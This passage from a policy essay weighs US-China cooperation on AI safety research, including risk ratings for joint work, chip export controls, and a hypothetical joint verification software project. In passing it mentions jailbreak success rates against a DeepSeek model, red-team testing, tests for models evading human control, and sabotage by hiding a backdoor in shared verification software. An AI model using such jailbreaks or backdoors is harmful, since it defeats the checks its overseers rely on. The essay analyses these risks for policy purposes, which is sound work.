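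Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation may come slowly at the federal level, and that California could go first and build trust on a smaller scale. The state is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could plausibly agree with a Chinese partner on how companies should report incidents, though it could not issue visas to Chinese testers or license exports.

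## What can be shared without strengthening a rival

If American and Chinese officials exchange best practices for testing models, as Treasury Secretary Bessent expects, each government will have to decide what its experts may share. A method that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it more powerful, and joint work can expose secrets that have little to do with safety. Bucknall and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper mainly to identify which kinds of joint research carry the most risk.

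### Four risks in four kinds of work

They consider four risks:

- The research could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or move ahead.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software.

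They then rate each risk in four areas of safety research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

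*Verification* means confirming a claim that somebody has made. For example, a company declares how much computing power it used to train a model, and inspectors check the figure. Checking the figure does not improve the model, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what the inspectors may learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors counting chips may also see the data centre's security measures.

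*Protocols* are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and a list of what to report about one. They mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because countries sometimes promote standards that favour their own companies.

One proposal for *infrastructure* is a shared computer cluster for safety research, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN. A partner could misuse it to develop something harmful, but the others would be more likely to notice than if the partner did the work in its own country.

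A joint *evaluation* could test a model's hacking ability. The testers would need to share knowledge of how attacks work, and perhaps their elicitation techniques, which can also improve models. For example, testers found some years ago that models do better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built this instruction into their models.

Verification and protocols seem easier to cooperate on because the parties can largely limit themselves to facts they both know or have agreed to show. Work on infrastructure and evaluation is more likely to give a rival new resources or knowledge, but Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid it.

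The ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution, and the differences between them are small. The standard behind them also seems uneven. For verification and protocols, the authors assume that the partners will leave out sensitive topics. For evaluation, the "moderate" rating for exposing secrets is based on tests of whether a model can help with hacking or with biological or nuclear weapons, although the paper notes that rivals could choose safer subjects, such as whether a model makes false statements. A joint test on one of those safer subjects might be no riskier than a verification project.

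They also chose not to compare benefits. An agreed definition of an incident is about as safe as joint work can be, but neither government would learn from it whether the other's models are dangerous, whereas a joint hacking test might reveal this. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues for such work in an opinion piece for China Daily. According to ITIF's summary, he argues that joint research, incident reporting and *red-team* tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can prevent accidents and avoid duplicated effort without any shared laws.

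Even talks about AI safety reveal information to a rival. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could presumably learn similar things about the United States.

### Safety methods that also improve models

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is mainly about the risk of helping a rival. It accepts that the United States has an interest in safer Chinese AI, but recommends keeping to non-technical topics because safety methods can improve more than a model's safety.

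Some safety methods can strengthen a rival directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that earn better ratings. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model more useful or more faithful to the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. Other methods can serve a second purpose. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, or to see whether its latest version has improved. *Interpretability* research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. According to RAND, such designs especially help developers with few advanced chips, such as those in China.

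Much of this research is already public, which weakens these examples as arguments against future exchanges. A Chinese laboratory doesn't need a dialogue with Americans to learn about human feedback, and one of the papers that Bucknall and colleagues cite on it came from a team at Peking University. The objection applies mainly to unpublished methods and private test questions.

RAND also raises the concern that a safety method could encourage a rival to take more risks even if it added nothing to a model's abilities, just as someone with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. American officials refused to give Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons partly because they feared it would then keep the weapons at higher readiness. If AI became easier to control, the Chinese military might likewise use it in more places while it was still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

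Whether this is a good reason to withhold a method depends on what is holding the Chinese military back. Help with safety could speed up deployment if the military is waiting for more reliable models, but if it would deploy them anyway, everyone is better off with safer ones. RAND gives no evidence about which is the case, and admits that non-technical cooperation could have the same effect.

RAND also considers the objection that China's skilled researchers will soon discover the same methods themselves. China's weapons scientists did develop safer explosives without a joint programme. RAND accepts that withholding a method may only delay its discovery, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. This answer is reasonable for methods that greatly improve a model, but less convincing for a method that mostly prevents accidents, since an accident could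 happen during the delay.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more willing to have the two countries discuss technical methods. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would still warn each other about new threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, they could discuss their broader approach to testing instead.

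He expects both sides to learn something. American researchers have worked on the safety of advanced AI for longer, while China has several years' experience of making companies register and test their models. Advances in safety might also come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with limited computing power.

Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a certain danger, the Americans can't take their word for it, but they can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This is probably true with scientists who do the work themselves, but it is less true with trade officials reading from prepared notes, and the Americans still can't tell whether anyone acts on what they know.

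The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, goes further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It wants both countries to publish their latest research on *alignment* (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and on keeping models under control. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China does not, partly because Chinese developers could build the results into open-weight models that people everywhere use. But alignment research includes human feedback and much interpretability research, so the proposal would release some of the results that RAND worries about most.

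### A method that adds 25 per cent safety and 2 per cent capability

Sheehan offers a rule of thumb for choosing what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but he doesn't say how to measure either effect.

A safeguard that makes a model "25 per cent safer" can do a lot against a casual user but almost nothing against a persistent one. With a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of CAISI's malicious requests. A safeguard that cut this to about 70 per cent would reduce harmful answers by a quarter. But if an attacker could try three times, with an independent 70 per cent chance of success each time, at least one attempt would succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

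A 2 per cent gain in capability is hard to detect. In the three institutes' reading test of 2024, differences in prompting produced a 9.4-point gap. A single team can avoid that problem by testing a model with the same prompts before and after applying the new method. It would still need about 4,800 questions in each run to tell a score of 50 per cent from one of 52 with 95 per cent confidence, whereas Cybench has only 40 puzzles. Comparing the answers question by question would somewhat reduce the number needed.

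Suppose such a gain means solving 51 tasks out of 100 instead of 50. On the scale that CAISI used for V4, this is worth about 7 points. V4 was 460 points behind the best American model, a distance that American developers had covered in roughly eight months, so the gain would be worth about four days of progress. A large improvement in safety would justify a gain that small, but 30 such methods would add up to almost four months.

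The country that owns a method can get some idea of the two numbers before sharing it by trying the method on the rival's models. CAISI could download DeepSeek's V4, train it with the new method and measure both effects without telling DeepSeek anything. The test would not show how the method works on unreleased models, or what ideas it might later give Chinese researchers. Nobody who studies the inside of a model can predict which discovery will lead to a more efficient design.

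Sheehan's approach doesn't require the two governments to agree on the numbers, because each decides for itself what to share. But officials may have to rely on figures from the company that invented the method, which could have commercial reasons to exaggerate the method's value to a competitor. The rule works best in obvious cases, such as a fix for a leak in the closed environment where testers run dangerous agents, and wouldn't give a clear answer for many elicitation techniques.

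### Should chips be part of the bargain?

Chips came up at the first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. American experts have since disagreed about whether chips belong in the talks. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the wider debate over whether to talk to China about AI does not follow party lines.

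Some writers want to keep AI safety talks separate from export controls. The Carnegie Endowment commentary rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety". Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it sees safety as a concession to someone else. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that China shouldn't use the talks to get chips, and that the United States shouldn't use them to hold back Chinese AI or to make Chinese companies stop publishing their models. They would also leave Chinese access to the strongest American models off the agenda.

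Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, also wants chips kept out of the talks, but he would tighten the controls at the same time. He describes three options in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The United States could loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten both sides, or apply "maximum pressure". McGuire prefers pressure, and estimates that much stricter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep to an agreement because it feared the United States would catch it cheating.

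Others share parts of this view. Domino Theory, a news site, reports that Anthropic supports tighter controls because a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before they are safe. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially. The same article quotes Bessent as doubting that the two countries would be having these discussions if China were far ahead. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that Trump feels freer to approve talks because he believes the United States is ahead. On this view, the lead makes Washington more willing to talk, but it may not make Beijing more willing to accept limits.

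One weakness in McGuire's argument is his own claim that fear of falling further behind is the main driver of China's AI policy. If so, a wider gap could make Beijing work even harder to catch up. He also says that nobody could verify an agreement today, and expects better American AI to solve this later, but doesn't explain how.

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Mallaby (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast with McGuire as his guest, argues that Washington had to choose in 2022 between countering a powerful China and stopping the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states. In his view, Washington lost the partner it needed to stop the spread by depriving China of chips. He suggests a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,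 in which the two AI powers would supply other countries with AI on condition that nobody publishes the weights of dangerous models.

McGuire replied on the podcast that China sees arms control as something the United States used to weaken the Soviet Union, so it would not have cooperated in good faith. He added that Washington shared the idea of coded nuclear locks with Moscow without helping it build weapons. Mallaby had just visited China, where he found laboratory leaders and academics seriously debating how to align models with human intentions, but their interest does not show what their government would sign. Mallaby's bargain would also hinder joint safety research, because American and Chinese testers rely on published weights to examine each other's models.

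Chinese writers describe the problem differently. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published by Tsinghua University, sees export controls as part of an American habit of treating technology as a security issue. She thinks this deepens mistrust and makes safety cooperation politically difficult when it is most needed. Xiao asks Washington to stop seeing China only as a rival and proposes joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing, without asking for chips in exchange.

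A post by China's state broadcaster in early September set two conditions for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that any rules would also bind its own companies. The think tank considers the second condition easier to meet than it sounds, because American authorities have already restricted some American models. The first would be harder to meet because many American officials regard Chinese progress in AI as a security threat in itself.

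China may also want American chips less than Mallaby's bargain assumes. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that the controls were absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about them as it worked towards self-sufficiency. According to an analysis from Fudan University, American conditions on chip sales, including routing the chips through the United States for testing, have increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. McGuire would answer that Chinese companies still complain about a shortage of computing power. Both can be true if the companies want the chips but the government doesn't want to depend on them.

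Events in 2026 don't settle the dispute. Beijing agreed to a dialogue after Washington relaxed its chip policy in January, and still called for closer coordination on AI safety after new restrictions in November. Neither change led to a verifiable commitment. Keeping chips out of the talks could let scientists continue their work while the governments argue about trade.

### What joint re-execution software would reveal

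The four risks can be tested on a specific project. Suppose American and Chinese scientists write software for re-running declared AI computations. They would begin with published models, then build emulators of each country's chips, and finally try the software on a company's real records.

| Stage | What the American side would reveal | What the Chinese side would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Published models on Nvidia chips | Little that isn't already public | Little, except perhaps how DeepSeek makes reproducible software run fast |
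| Emulators for both countries' chips | Nvidia's proprietary routines, if the company helps | How Huawei's chips add and round numbers |
| A company's real records | Custom code, batch sizes and the division of work among chips; weights and inputs to whoever runs the check | The same |

The project would do little to advance AI in general. An emulator is far too slow to replace real chips, though faster reproducible software would help any developer track down faults. A rival would gain more from a company's custom code, which could show it how to serve more users with fewer chips. Batch sizes could also reveal how busy a company's service is. The low ratings that Bucknall and colleagues give verification therefore fit the first stage much better than the last.

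Sabotage is a risk at every stage. A programmer could hide an instruction that makes the software report a match for false records that contain a secret mark. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Open publication would also take the software outside most American export rules, but not any unpublished chip designs the teams used to write it.

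The two teams could also write separate emulators from a common specification and run them on the same inputs. A difference in the outputs would point to a mistake or tampering, and neither team would have to run the other's code. Two research groups working outside China have already reached the same description of how Nvidia's A100 adds numbers, so the method is realistic for chips that both sides can buy.

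Huawei's chips would be the harder case because the Chinese side would have to reveal something new about its hardware, while much of what it learned about Nvidia's would already be public. It might refuse, as Chinese scientists did in the 1990s when Americans asked for recordings of mining blasts.
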